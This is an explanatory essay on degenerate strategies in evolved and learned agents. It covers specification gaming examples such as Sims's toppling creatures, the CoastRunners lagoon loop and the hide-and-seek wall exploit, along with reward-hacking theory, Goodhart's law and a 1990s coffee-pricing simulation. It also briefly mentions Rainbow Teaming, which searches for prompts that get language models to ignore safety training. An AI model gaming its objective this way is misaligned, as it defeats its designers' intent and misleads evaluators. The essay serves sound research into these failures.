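# Degenerate strategies in evolved agents when the objective leaves out a constraint

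## What evolved agents are and when a strategy counts as degenerate

An evolved agent is a decision rule, neural network, prompt or program that a computer has bred instead of a programmer writing it by hand. The computer generates many candidates, scores them, keeps and alters the best, and repeats this for as many rounds as the budget allows. A human designer writes the score, and usually also the simulation in which the candidates earn it, but doesn't specify the behaviour. This makes the method good at finding solutions that nobody had thought of. But if the score or the simulation leaves out something the designer took for granted, the search can also settle on a degenerate strategy, which is behaviour that scores very well but defeats the designer's purpose.

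### One generation of a genetic algorithm

The genetic algorithm is the textbook form of evolutionary search. *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) describes a program that starts with a population of genotypes, typically strings of binary digits or parameters. The program reads each genotype to build a phenotype (the thing that behaves), evaluates the phenotypes, and makes new genotypes by copying, mutating and combining those of the fittest.

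*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from people who work with these algorithms. It gives the distance a legged robot walks before it falls as an intuitive score for a walking task. Suppose eight bits encode a walking controller, four for stride length and four for pace, so that 11010010 means a stride setting of 13 and a pace setting of 2. The search can only reach gaits that this format can express.

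To evaluate the population, the program decodes each string, runs the resulting controller in a simulator and records how far the robot travels. That distance is the controller's fitness. Selection uses no other information about the gait, so a graceful walk and a lurching one that cover the same distance receive the same fitness.

Selection then draws parents at random, with better odds for higher scores. If four controllers covered 6, 3, 2 and 1 metres and the odds are proportional to distance, their chances on each draw are 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/12. (Some of the many variants also carry the best individual over unchanged.) Crossover combines two parents. If 11010010 and 01101011 are cut in the middle and the front of the first is joined to the back of the second, the child is 11011011, which has the first parent's long stride and the second's quick pace. Mutation flips each bit with some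 small probability. If it flips the last one, the child becomes 11011010 and its pace setting drops from 11 to 10. The children make up the next generation, and the cycle repeats until scores level off or the computing time runs out.

In this loop, a controller leaves more descendants only because it scores higher than its neighbours. Nothing in the loop refers to the robot's purpose.

The genotype can be something other than a bit string, with individuals still selected by score. Sims pointed out that variable-length genotypes, such as expressions in the programming language Lisp, allow a wider range of results than a fixed-length string. For a neural network, the genotype can be the list of connection weights, which mutation changes by adding small random numbers. A group at the University of Freiburg used a method of this family to evolve players of Atari video games. In GenProg, a system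 for repairing buggy software, the individual is a program and its fitness is the number of tests it passes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have more recently handed the recombination step to large language models, which can make large, coherent edits to a program where older methods swapped fragments more or less blindly. Researchers have used this approach to evolve control policies, mathematical functions and "harnesses" (the code that determines how a language model goes about a task). The individual can also be a prompt, as in Rainbow Teaming, which searches for prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training.

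### The creatures that fell over

An early experiment by Sims shows how a strategy can score well without achieving the experiment's purpose. He evolved the bodies and brains of virtual creatures together. The bodies were made of connected blocks, and the brains were small neural networks that set the torque at each joint. On land, in a simulation with gravity and friction, a creature's fitness was its average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds of life. Sims had hoped for limbs or snake-like motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to extend the motion.

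A uniform pole that topples about its foot moves its centre of mass sideways by half its height, so a taller pole has a higher average speed over the ten seconds, and it needs no muscles. Sims had to close this loophole by letting each body settle under gravity at the start of the simulation, before rewarding any motion.

Four things need to be kept apart. The intended goal is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. Sims wanted creatures that move themselves across the ground. The objective, or fitness function, is the written score, which in this case was average ground velocity. A constraint is a requirement that an acceptable strategy must meet whatever its score. The missing constraint was that speed must come from the creature's own movement and not from the height at which it starts. The environment model is whatever turns an agent's actions into outcomes,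 such as a simulation, a model fitted to data or an automatic evaluator. For Sims's creatures it was the physics simulator, which correctly simulated towers falling over.

A degenerate strategy is one that selection favours under the given objective and environment model but that fails the intended goal. It usually breaks a constraint that neither the objective nor the model included, and it often pushes some quantity to an extreme, as it did with height here. The exploit is the omission or error together with the behaviour that uses it (free potential energy, and falling). Specification gaming and reward hacking are broader terms for scoring well on the written objective without achieving the intended goal, and people use them for any agent, evolved or not.

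The missing constraint can also be commercial. A designer who evolves brand managers for a simulated coffee market may want profit without a collapse in market share (one seller's fraction of all sales), but score the agents only on profit. In coevolution, the rival managers evolve too, so each agent's environment includes opponents that change from one generation to the next and affect its score.

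### A flawed score or a permissive environment

Dharna and colleagues sort these failures by where the flaw lies. In some cases the score is at fault, and the agent earns it through behaviour that is valid under the scoring rules but inconsistent with the goal behind them. In others the score is reasonable, but the environment does not enforce something the designer assumed, so the agent gets around the challenge through a glitch or an omission. Many of their cases come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. The distinction also applies to evolved agents, because in both methods behaviour persists when it scores well.

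In the dungeon game NetHack, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. This happens too rarely to be useful as a training signal, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's points, which a player gets for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. This score is flawed, as a 2021 competition showed when many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

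The first version of a hide-and-seek simulation is an example of a permissive environment, because its designers had not given the playing field a boundary. The hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall, held it between themselves and the seekers, and ran away forever. Their score was fine because they stayed hidden.

But Dharna and colleagues call the line between flaws in the score and weaknesses in the environment "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the environment's constraints jointly specify the task. The hide-and-seek team, for example, both put up walls and added a penalty for straying too far, so their case could fit either category. In a set of combat tasks built on the game StarCraft II, agents ran out of the zone in which the training software controlled them, and the game's competent built-in player then took over and fought for them. This case counts as an environmental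 weakness because the researchers fixed it by changing the boundary logic. Dharna and colleagues note that they would have classed the same behaviour as a flaw in the score if the researchers had instead reduced the agents' reward whenever the built-in player took over.

So the category depends partly on which repair somebody chose. Lehman and colleagues list Sims's creatures under misspecified fitness functions, but letting the body settle before scoring begins could equally count as a change to the starting conditions or to the score. The distinction still helps in deciding where to look for a repair. A flawed score generally calls for changing what the agent is rewarded for, while a permissive environment, which includes simulator errors such as a collision routine that gives agents free energy, calls for an added rule or a bug fix. The distinction is less useful for explaining causes.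 In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The points system was at fault, but it would probably have done no harm if the targets had not come back or the course had lacked a lagoon.

### Poor strategies, degenerate strategies and good surprises

A poor strategy has a low or middling score and fails the goal. The search has stalled or has not run for long enough, so more generations or a larger population may help. A degenerate strategy also fails the goal, but its score is high because the search has worked. A designer who mistakes it for a poor strategy will respond by optimising harder on the same objective, which will most likely refine the exploit.

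"Fails the intended goal" still needs a threshold, and researchers on reward hacking have tried to supply one. They call a rule for choosing actions a policy, the intended goal expressed as a number the true reward, and the objective as written the proxy reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) defines a proxy as unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant and so ranks no policy above another. Making the proxy narrower by leaving terms out usually doesn't help. Non-trivial unhackable pairs do exist if the choice is among deterministic policies or a finite list of random ones. But the definition is too strict to be a useful test for degenerate strategies,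 since nearly every imperfect objective fails it, including many that work well enough in practice.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measure against a base policy instead, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that base policy, so that it is at least a sensible thing to optimise. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition as

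$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $J_r$ is the expected true reward, $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ the policy that is optimal for the proxy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the base policy. In a traffic simulation where the true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time, a controller counts as reward hacking if commutes come out longer than they do with typical human driving.

This definition fits the falling creatures well. If the true reward is distance covered under a creature's own power, the tower scores about zero, and any creature that shuffles forward clumsily does better. But the definition needs a number for the goal, which the designer failed to write down, and a baseline, which a new task may not have. It would also accept an agent that breaks a rule the designer cares about but still scores slightly above the baseline. The definition used here therefore keeps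 constraints separate from the amount of goal achieved, so a strategy that breaks a firm requirement is unacceptable even if its total looks good.

A surprising strategy is not necessarily degenerate. Lehman and colleagues devote a category to solutions that were unexpected but legitimate. In one experiment, digital organisms followed a trail of nutrients and lost fitness for every step off it. They could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best of them to overshoot by one step. In one run, however, an organism achieved a perfect score by evolving a step counter and stopping exactly at the end. In another experiment, a program evolved for a signal-routing task seemed to have too few rules to be correct. The experimenters tested it on every possible input, expecting to find a bug in the fitness calculation, but it passed every case. It needed fewer rules because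 it relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated them.

The case of a six-legged robot is less clear-cut. Its designers wanted a large repertoire of gaits so that it could keep walking after damage. The MAP-Elites algorithm searched for the fastest gait at every combination of how long each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that the robot couldn't walk without any foot touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class this as a valid solution. Eight years later, Dharna and colleagues call it an exploit and group it with the creatures that fell over. Both readings are defensible because they assume different goals. The gait is useful if the robot's legs are broken but unacceptable if it carries a camera on its back. Whether a strategy is degenerate therefore depends on the goal as well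 as the behaviour.

### The two collections as evidence

Much of what researchers know about degenerate strategies comes from these two collections of anecdotes. For the earlier one, the organisers sent a call to mailing lists on digital evolution, received 90 submissions and picked 32 stories, representing the work of over 50 researchers. They call the result a "greatest hits" collection. The 2026 sequel shares two of the organisers, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, and covers machine learning as a whole. It has 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers, of which 16 are new and 10 come from the public record.

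The two collections are valuable because the accounts are mostly first-hand, and many describe the score, the exploit and the repair in enough detail to show the mechanism. They cannot show how often such exploits happen, because nobody counted the runs in which evolution did what the designer wanted or did something dull. The calls for submissions also selected for striking cases. The one for *AI Finds A Way* asked for stories in which AI "surprised its creators", especially where the behaviour could be seen as unsafe.

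Other biases lead the collections to undercount exploits. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers conventionally report only the final, successful experiments, so researchers fix an exploit and never mention it. Exploits that nobody noticed are also missing. We can't tell from the collections which effects are larger. Lehman and colleagues judge that the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners is likely through a gap between what they meant to select and what they did select. This ranks kinds of surprise but doesn't estimate the share of all runs that go wrong. They suggest surveying practitioners next, which would at least measure how often people remember being surprised.

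## Why an omitted constraint drives a strategy to an extreme

Sims's creatures grew tall because extra height added speed and nothing in the score penalized height. The same thing can happen in a problem with only one number to choose.

### One price, three objectives

The following market is an illustration with invented numbers. A seller and one rival compete for 1,000 buyers. Each unit costs the seller $1, and the rival charges $2. At price $p$ the seller's market share is

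$$s(p) = \frac{1}{1+e^{2(p-2)}},$$

so the two split the market evenly at equal prices, and buyers leave quickly as the seller's price rises above the rival's. (Everyone buys from one of the two, because the formula has no option of not buying.) An evolved agent here is just a price, which mutation moves up or down by a few cents. The designer wants profit, which is the margin per unit, $p-1$, times the number of buyers.

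| Price | Buyers | Margin per unit | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 982 | −$1.00 | −$982 |
| $1.00 | 881 | $0 | $0 |
| $1.50 | 731 | $0.50 | $366 |
| $2.00 | 500 | $1.00 | $500 |
| $2.50 | 269 | $1.50 | $403 |
| $3.00 | 119 | $2.00 | $238 |
| $4.00 | 18 | $3.00 | $54 |
| $5.00 | 2.5 | $4.00 | $10 |

Suppose the designer scores agents on margin alone. A higher price always scores better, because each extra dollar of price adds a dollar of margin. Selection therefore raises the price until it reaches whatever cap exists. With a cap of $5, about 2.5 buyers remain and profit is about $10. In a real evolutionary run, the cap may be the largest number the genotype can encode, which the designer probably picked for convenience.

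Scoring on market share alone has the opposite effect. Every price cut wins a few more buyers, so the price falls to the lowest value the simulation allows. If that is $0, the seller has 98 percent of the market and loses about $982. If the simulation allowed negative prices (paying people to take the product), the loss would have no limit. At −$5 it would be about $6,000.

Profit behaves differently. It equals $1000\,(p-1)\,s(p)$, and the slope of the share curve is $s'(p) = -2s(1-s)$. Setting the derivative of profit to zero gives the first-order condition

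$$s + (p-1)\,s' = 0, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{1}{p-1} = 2\,(1-s(p)).$$

The left side is the proportional gain in margin from a small price rise, and the right side is the proportional loss of buyers. At $2 both equal 1, so one more cent raises the margin by 1 percent and drives away 1 percent of the buyers. The gain is larger between $1 and $2 and the loss is larger above $2, so the only solution is $p = 2$, with a 50 percent share and $500 of profit.

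Scoring on margin removes the right side of this balance, and scoring on share removes the left. In either case, the remaining side favors moving the price in the same direction at every price, so selection drives the price to a boundary. This can happen without a bug or an especially capable agent.

### Russell's remark

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014). When a system optimises a function of $n$ variables but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

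Omitting a constraint often drives a strategy to an extreme, but not always. If a variable doesn't affect the score, selection doesn't act on it, and mutation makes it drift. The colour of the seller's packaging would drift this way if buyers didn't care about it. A variable is pushed steadily to an extreme only when the search can get more of something scored by giving up something unscored. In the pricing example, the demand curve creates this trade-off.

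*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises another exception. It accepts that Russell's claim is likely true if maximising or minimising the scored variables takes them to unusual values, but suggests that the claim may not hold if they only need to take plausible ones. Suppose the designer scores the seller on how close its margin comes to $1.50. The price then settles at $2.50 and profit is $403. This isn't the best price, but it isn't extreme either.

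### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about this kind of trade-off. In its model, a human cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and the human's utility $U$ rises with each of them. A shared resource limit, $C(s) \le 0$ for a state of the world $s$, rules out states in which too many attributes are high at once. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so once the limit binds, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

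The human writes a proxy objective that rewards only $J$ of the $L$ attributes. A robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about how the robot searches, so an evolutionary algorithm counts as the robot if it brings the proxy close to that value.

They first prove that if the process settles on some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. Russell remarked that this often happens, and the proof gives assumptions under which it always does when the process settles. Suppose an unmentioned attribute were still above its floor. Lowering it slightly would free some of the shared resource, which the robot could spend on a proxy attribute. The proxy would then rise, so the process had not reached its best state.

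An attribute at its minimum may still be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which the overall result is bad.

1. Choose any utility level $u$, however low, and consider all the feasible states that provide at least $u$. Assume that this set is compact, which loosely means that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than $u$.
2. A continuous function has a maximum on a compact set, so one of these acceptable states has the highest proxy score among them.
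3. Starting from that state, lower an unmentioned attribute and spend the freed resource on a proxy attribute. If the floor is low enough to allow this, the new state is feasible and has a strictly higher proxy score.
4. The new state can't be acceptable, because step 2 already picked the highest-scoring acceptable state. So a search that converges on the highest feasible proxy score must end with utility below $u$.

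Since $u$ was arbitrary, the outcome can be as bad as one likes if the floors are low enough. The converse also holds. If the compactness condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that a robot can push to its maximum while utility keeps returning to at least $u$. One way to satisfy the condition is through diminishing returns: the utility from a little more of an attribute, divided by what it uses of the shared resource, must fall towards zero as the attribute grows. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add two technical requirements, that utility and cost are sums of separate terms for each attribute and that the marginal cost never gets close to zero.)

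Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers score only revenue and quality. If, for illustration, revenue and quality start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none can fall below zero, utility starts at 16. As the system shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, utility rises to a peak of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The proxy score, which is revenue plus quality, is only 10 at that point and can still rise, so the shift continues until revenue and quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The proxy score and utility are then both about 14.1, which leaves utility lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot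 a similar rise and fall, and find that utility eventually drops below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers score.

In this version the damage is modest because nothing can fall below zero. A referee's summary on the NeurIPS review page for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) says that, roughly, an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region. This makes the theorem sound less surprising, but it points to the right practical question, which is how far the omitted quantity can fall. Scoring the seller on margin can cost at most the $500 it would otherwise have earned, because the number of buyers can't fall below zero, whereas scoring it on share can cost any amount if prices can go negative.

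### When an omission is harmless

Most objectives leave out nearly everything their designers care about, and most of these omissions never matter. One reason is that the omitted quantity may improve along with the score. A score based on share leaves out profit, but as long as the price is above $2, a price cut raises both. If the simulation doesn't allow prices below $2, selection on share ends at $2 and earns the full $500. (Evolved traits can also be linked through the genome or the body, and such links don't always help the designer.)

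The omitted constraint may also not bind. Suppose the designer wants at least 40 percent of the market but scores only profit. The profit-maximising price gives 50 percent, so the agents meet the requirement anyway. If the designer needs 60 percent, the price has to fall to about $1.80, where profit is $478, and agents selected on profit alone will miss that target. Whether a constraint binds can also change with circumstances. If the unit cost rises from $1 to $2, the profit-maximising price becomes about $2.64 and the share drops to 22 percent. The agents now miss the 40 percent requirement although the objective is unchanged, so their meeting it at the old cost would have been poor evidence that the designer could safely leave it out.

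An omission can also be too small to reverse any choice. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and whose owner values all three equally. An objective that rewards only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one, but an objective that rewards only the attic ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that details can be left out if together they matter less than any single detail that remains.

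Finally, the search may be too weak to reach the extreme. If a population of sellers starts at $1.20 and evolves under the margin score, its profit rises from $166 to $500 before it starts to fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, near the starting state, gains on the proxy also raise true utility, provided that the proxy covers the attributes that add the most utility per unit of resource and that the robot doesn't waste resources. A wasteful robot could destroy a large amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy, so utility would fall immediately.

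*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for very capable AI systems. It studies fixed objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them. Under the paper's conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there. Limiting capability by the right amount gives valuable outcomes under the same conditions. One condition is that nearly all outcomes in the environment are close to worthless, which need not hold for a small simulated market. The right limit is also hard to find. To stop the pricing run at $2, a designer has to measure profit, and a designer who can do that easily could have scored the agents on profit.

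Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed proxy rewards for several reinforcement learning environments. Optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. We can't estimate the rate of reward hacking for ordinary objectives from nine settings with deliberate flaws, but the results show that a flawed proxy doesn't always lead to a bad result.

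### Testing the pricing example for hackability

Skalse and colleagues define hackability as a property of a pair of reward functions. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected totals that a policy $\pi$ earns under the two functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

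The two functions then disagree about which policy is better, and ties don't count as disagreement.

In the pricing example, a policy is a price. If the seller can charge anything up to $5, the pair of margin and profit is hackable, since moving from $2 to $5 raises the margin from $1 to $4 but cuts profit from $500 to $10. If the cap is $2 and the seller must pick one price and keep it, the pair becomes unhackable, because a higher price then raises both margin and profit. So whether an objective is hackable depends on the available policies as well as on its formula.

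Suppose the seller can vary its price at random and is scored on its average margin. A seller who charges $1 half the time and $2 the other half has an average margin of $0.50 and an average profit of $250. A seller who always charges $1.40 has a margin of only $0.40 but earns about $307. The first seller scores higher on margin but lower on profit, so the pair of scores is hackable again, even with the $2 cap. This is a small instance of Skalse and colleagues' impossibility result for the set of all policies. They acknowledge, however, that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In this market, selection on margin would do no harm, because it would still end at a steady $2, the most profitable price under the cap.

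The looser test in *Correlated Proxies*, which compares the proxy's optimum with ordinary behaviour, is more useful here. If ordinary behaviour means charging about $1.50 and earning $366, the margin score passes only if the cap is about $2.61 or lower.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects Skalse and colleagues' guarantee for finite sets of policies. The guarantee also requires that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) don't all lie on a single line. This condition excludes only degenerate cases.

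### Goodhart's law and the strength of selection

This family of failures is usually called Goodhart's law, which Skalse and colleagues trace to a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives the familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is too strong as a universal statement, since margin is a good target for the seller up to a price of $2. Theorists have recently tried to work out when the law holds.

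*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models optimisation as keeping only the cases whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. Many evolutionary algorithms select parents this way. In the weak form of the law, the proxy and the goal become uncorrelated among the survivors, so further selection no longer improves the goal. In the strong form, the expected value of the goal falls as the threshold rises. In the benign form, the correlation also fades, but the goal still approaches its maximum.

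Which form applies depends heavily on how common extreme values are in the tails of the distributions. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously*, for the distributions studied, optimisation stays useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy between goal and proxy. As the discrepancy's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

Suppose 9,990 of 10,000 candidates have scores that are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and reflect their true value. The other 10 use a glitch that scores 100, but their true value is zero. If the designer keeps the 1,000 top-scoring candidates, only 1 percent of them use the glitch, and the group's average true value is about 9.4. If the designer keeps only the top 10, all of them use the glitch and their average true value is zero.

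In an evolutionary algorithm, glitch users soon dominate even under the milder rule. If the 1,000 survivors reproduce in proportion to their scores and the offspring inherit the glitch, the 10 users will parent nearly 10 percent of the next 10,000 candidates. Those offspring will then take about 960 of the next 1,000 places. Because the effect of selection compounds over rounds, a designer who judges the risk by how gently each round selects will underestimate it.

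### Proxies that leave nothing out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers only proxies that omit an attribute completely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's (2026) objection that a proxy can instead depend on every attribute but be simpler than what the human values. The paper responds with a condition under which some proxies that depend on every attribute are still catastrophic. Adding the missing attribute to the score is therefore not always enough, since the score can still weigh it wrongly.

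Their simplest model has a finite number of states, which the human and the agent each value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the two disagree on at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states. If the human rates no state as perfect and doesn't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when $\beta$ is large enough to allow a single disagreement. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches. The human values the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one is a crash. The agent's values match on the first three, but it values the crash at 1.

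Cross and colleagues represent optimisation of strength $k$ by multiplying each state's initial probability by $e^{kg}$, where $g$ is the agent's value for that state, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Selection without mutation would have the same effect after $k$ generations if each setting left offspring in proportion to $e^{g}$. Starting from equal probabilities, the crash has a 31 percent chance after one generation, 70 percent after ten and 99 percent after fifty. Expected human value falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.26 after ten generations and almost to zero after fifty.

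This result shows that a catastrophic proxy with a single error can exist, not that training is likely to put that error on the worst state. If the human rates several states as perfect, a catastrophic proxy needs more disagreements than there are perfect states. In Cross and colleagues' continuous model, however, catastrophic proxies exist no matter how strict the training guarantee is. Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should limit optimisation pressure instead of relying on training alone.

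*The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves a weaker result about omitted terms. If the true reward is the training reward plus a missing term, then under the paper's conditions, the best policy for the training reward is strictly worse than the best policy for the true reward. The pricing example fits this form in logarithms, because log profit is log margin plus the log of the number of buyers. But the loss could be as small as one cent, so this result alone doesn't predict an extreme strategy.

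*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a simulation exploitable if it ranks one policy above another while the real environment ranks them in the opposite order. On the set of all policies that may change over time, every simulation is exploitable unless it ranks all policies equally or ranks them exactly as reality does. The guarantee that holds for rewards when the search is restricted to a finite list of policies doesn't hold for simulations. So a designer with a perfect objective can still get a strategy that works only in the simulation.

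Errors in an objective can also help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy gradient training, which adjusts a system so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. Under its assumptions, mediocre outputs can become so likely that training on the true reward stalls for an arbitrarily long time. Training on a proxy reward that wrongly scores those outputs low avoids the stall and reaches a high true reward sooner. The proof doesn't cover evolutionary search, but populations also get stuck on mediocre solutions, so some errors in a fitness function could plausibly help there too.

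## Evolved brand managers in a simulated coffee market

The seller in the pricing example is invented, but researchers working with real sales data ran into the same problem. In the 1990s David Midgley and Robert Marks, of the Australian Graduate School of Management, and Lee Cooper, of the University of California, Los Angeles, bred artificial brand managers to set prices and promotions for brands of ground coffee. Several times the agents settled on prices that were profitable only in the simulation, because it lacked a rule or a limit that human managers faced. *Breeding Competitive Strategies* (Midgley, Marks and Cooper, 1997) describes the first agents, and *Refining the Breeding of Hybrid Strategies* (Marks, Midgley and Cooper, 1997) describes a more elaborate version and a loophole that the first version had hidden.

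### The data and the score

The supermarket checkout scanner data cover nine brands or groups of brands over 52 weeks in three grocery chains serving two American cities. They record sales, prices, newspaper advertisements ("features"), in-store displays and store coupons. Midgley and colleagues concentrated on one chain, where Folgers, Maxwell House and Chock Full O'Nuts together had 77 percent of the market. These brands typically sold for some weeks at a high shelf price without promotion, then at a sharply reduced, advertised price.

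The environment model was a simulator called Casper. Cooper presents it in *Market-Share Analysis* as a tool for managers to study past data and try out plans. Casper takes one week's prices and promotions for all brands. One fitted model predicts each brand's market share, another predicts the chain's total coffee sales, and multiplying the two gives each brand's sales. Casper then calculates profits.

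The models were good by the usual standards. The market-share model accounted for 93 percent of the variation in the data used to fit it and 85 percent in data held back for testing. The total-volume model accounted for 91 percent. The profit margins were rougher because the researchers had to estimate costs from public accounts. But Casper forecasts one week at a time and doesn't track how much coffee shoppers already have at home. This omission does little harm when a manager wants to predict the effect of next week's discount, but it matters a great deal when a search can repeat the discount every week.

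An agent's fitness was its estimated weekly profit alone, and market share was used only to calculate sales. Neither 1997 paper discusses market share as a goal in itself, and later versions, such as the one in *Co-Evolving Better Strategies in Oligopolistic Price Wars*, still had brand managers maximise profit. So the coffee work isn't evidence about what happens when a profit score leaves out market share. The omissions that caused trouble involved the shop and its customers.

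### A brand manager in 134 bits

Each week an agent picked one of four actions, each combining a price with a level of promotion. Midgley and colleagues chose these actions from common patterns in the historical data. For Folgers, the lowest price was $1.87 a pound, with features in 95 percent of the chain's stores and displays in 69 percent. The other actions were $2.07 with features in 83 percent of stores, and $2.38 and $2.59 with no promotion.

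The agent remembers only the previous week. Three brands with four actions each give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible market states, and the agent needs two bits to specify its next action in each state, for a total of 128 bits. The first week has no previous week to look up, so another six bits (two per brand) supply a fictitious one, which brings the string to 134 bits. The brand manager is a lookup table. If Folgers charged its lowest price last week and the other two brands charged their highest, the agent finds the entry for that combination and takes the action listed there.

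With eight actions per brand there are 512 states, and each entry needs three bits, so the string has 1,536 bits plus nine for the fictitious week, or 1,545. *Refining the Breeding of Hybrid Strategies* gives 21,545, which is probably a misprint. Midgley and colleagues give 1,536 for the same table, and Marks and colleagues call the growth from 134 bits "more than an order of magnitude", which fits 1,545 much better than 21,545, about 160 times the original length.

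The population contained 25 strings, any of which could play any brand. Every generation, each string played 50-week games against all 325 distinct pairs of opponents, for a total of 8,125 games. A run lasted 100 generations, or more than 40 million simulated weeks. It took about 75 minutes on a minicomputer, because the program calculated the profits for all 64 combinations of actions in advance and looked them up.

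Using one population for all three brands had a drawback, because the same string earned different profits depending on which brand it played. Marks and colleagues later gave each brand its own population, as did Shiraz, Marks and colleagues (1998) in *Using Genetic Algorithms to Breed Competitive Marketing Strategies*. Over 50 runs of each design, the average Folgers agent's weekly profit rose from less than $600 to almost $700.

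### Why every brand chose its lowest price

In the first runs, agents could choose any of their four actions in any week. All three brands converged on their lowest price. Marks and colleagues describe them as locked into low pricing and low profits, which seems odd for agents selected on profit.

The figures for Folgers show how it can happen. Marks and colleagues list a price elasticity of −4.4, meaning that a 1 percent price rise reduces sales by roughly 4.4 percent, and a variable cost of $1.39 a pound. As a simplification, suppose that this elasticity holds at every price, and ignore rivals and promotions. (The fitted model has over 180 parameters and does neither.) Cutting the price from $2.59 to $1.87 then multiplies sales by

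$$\left(\frac{2.59}{1.87}\right)^{4.4} \approx 4.2.$$

The margin drops from $1.20 to $0.48, or 0.4 times its old value. The price cut therefore multiplies profit by 4.2 × 0.4, or about 1.7.

But many of the new buyers come from other brands. Midgley and colleagues cite Gupta (1988), who studied household purchases and concluded that coffee promotions gained more from brand switching than from people buying early or stocking up. When all three brands cut their prices together, they have few customers left to take from one another. Suppose, for illustration, that each then sells only twice its old volume. Its profit is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times what it was. If Folgers alone goes back to $2.59, its sales fall by a factor of 4.2, and both its volume and its profit end up at about 0.48 times their original levels.

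| Folgers' profit, relative to all brands charging a high price | Rivals charge a high price | Rivals charge a low price |
|---|---|---|
| Folgers charges $2.59 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Folgers charges $1.87 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

With these numbers the low price is better for Folgers whatever its rivals do, yet all three brands end up worse off than when they started. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Marks and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which a low price pays only while competitors aren't also charging one, and the agents get stuck because they can't predict what competitors will do. On either account, selection can favour a strategy with a poor absolute score, because in coevolution an agent only has to do better than the alternatives against its current opponents, and those opponents are lowering their prices too.

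The agents set low prices because the simulation let total coffee sales grow when prices fell. According to Midgley and colleagues, the agents would probably have failed in the other direction, converging on a high, collusive price, if the simulation had covered only market shares.

Human managers couldn't do this, because the supermarket didn't let them. The chain promoted only one major brand at a time, for one week. Midgley and colleagues turned this policy into two rules:

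- No brand could charge its lowest price two weeks in a row.
- Only one brand could charge its lowest price in any week.

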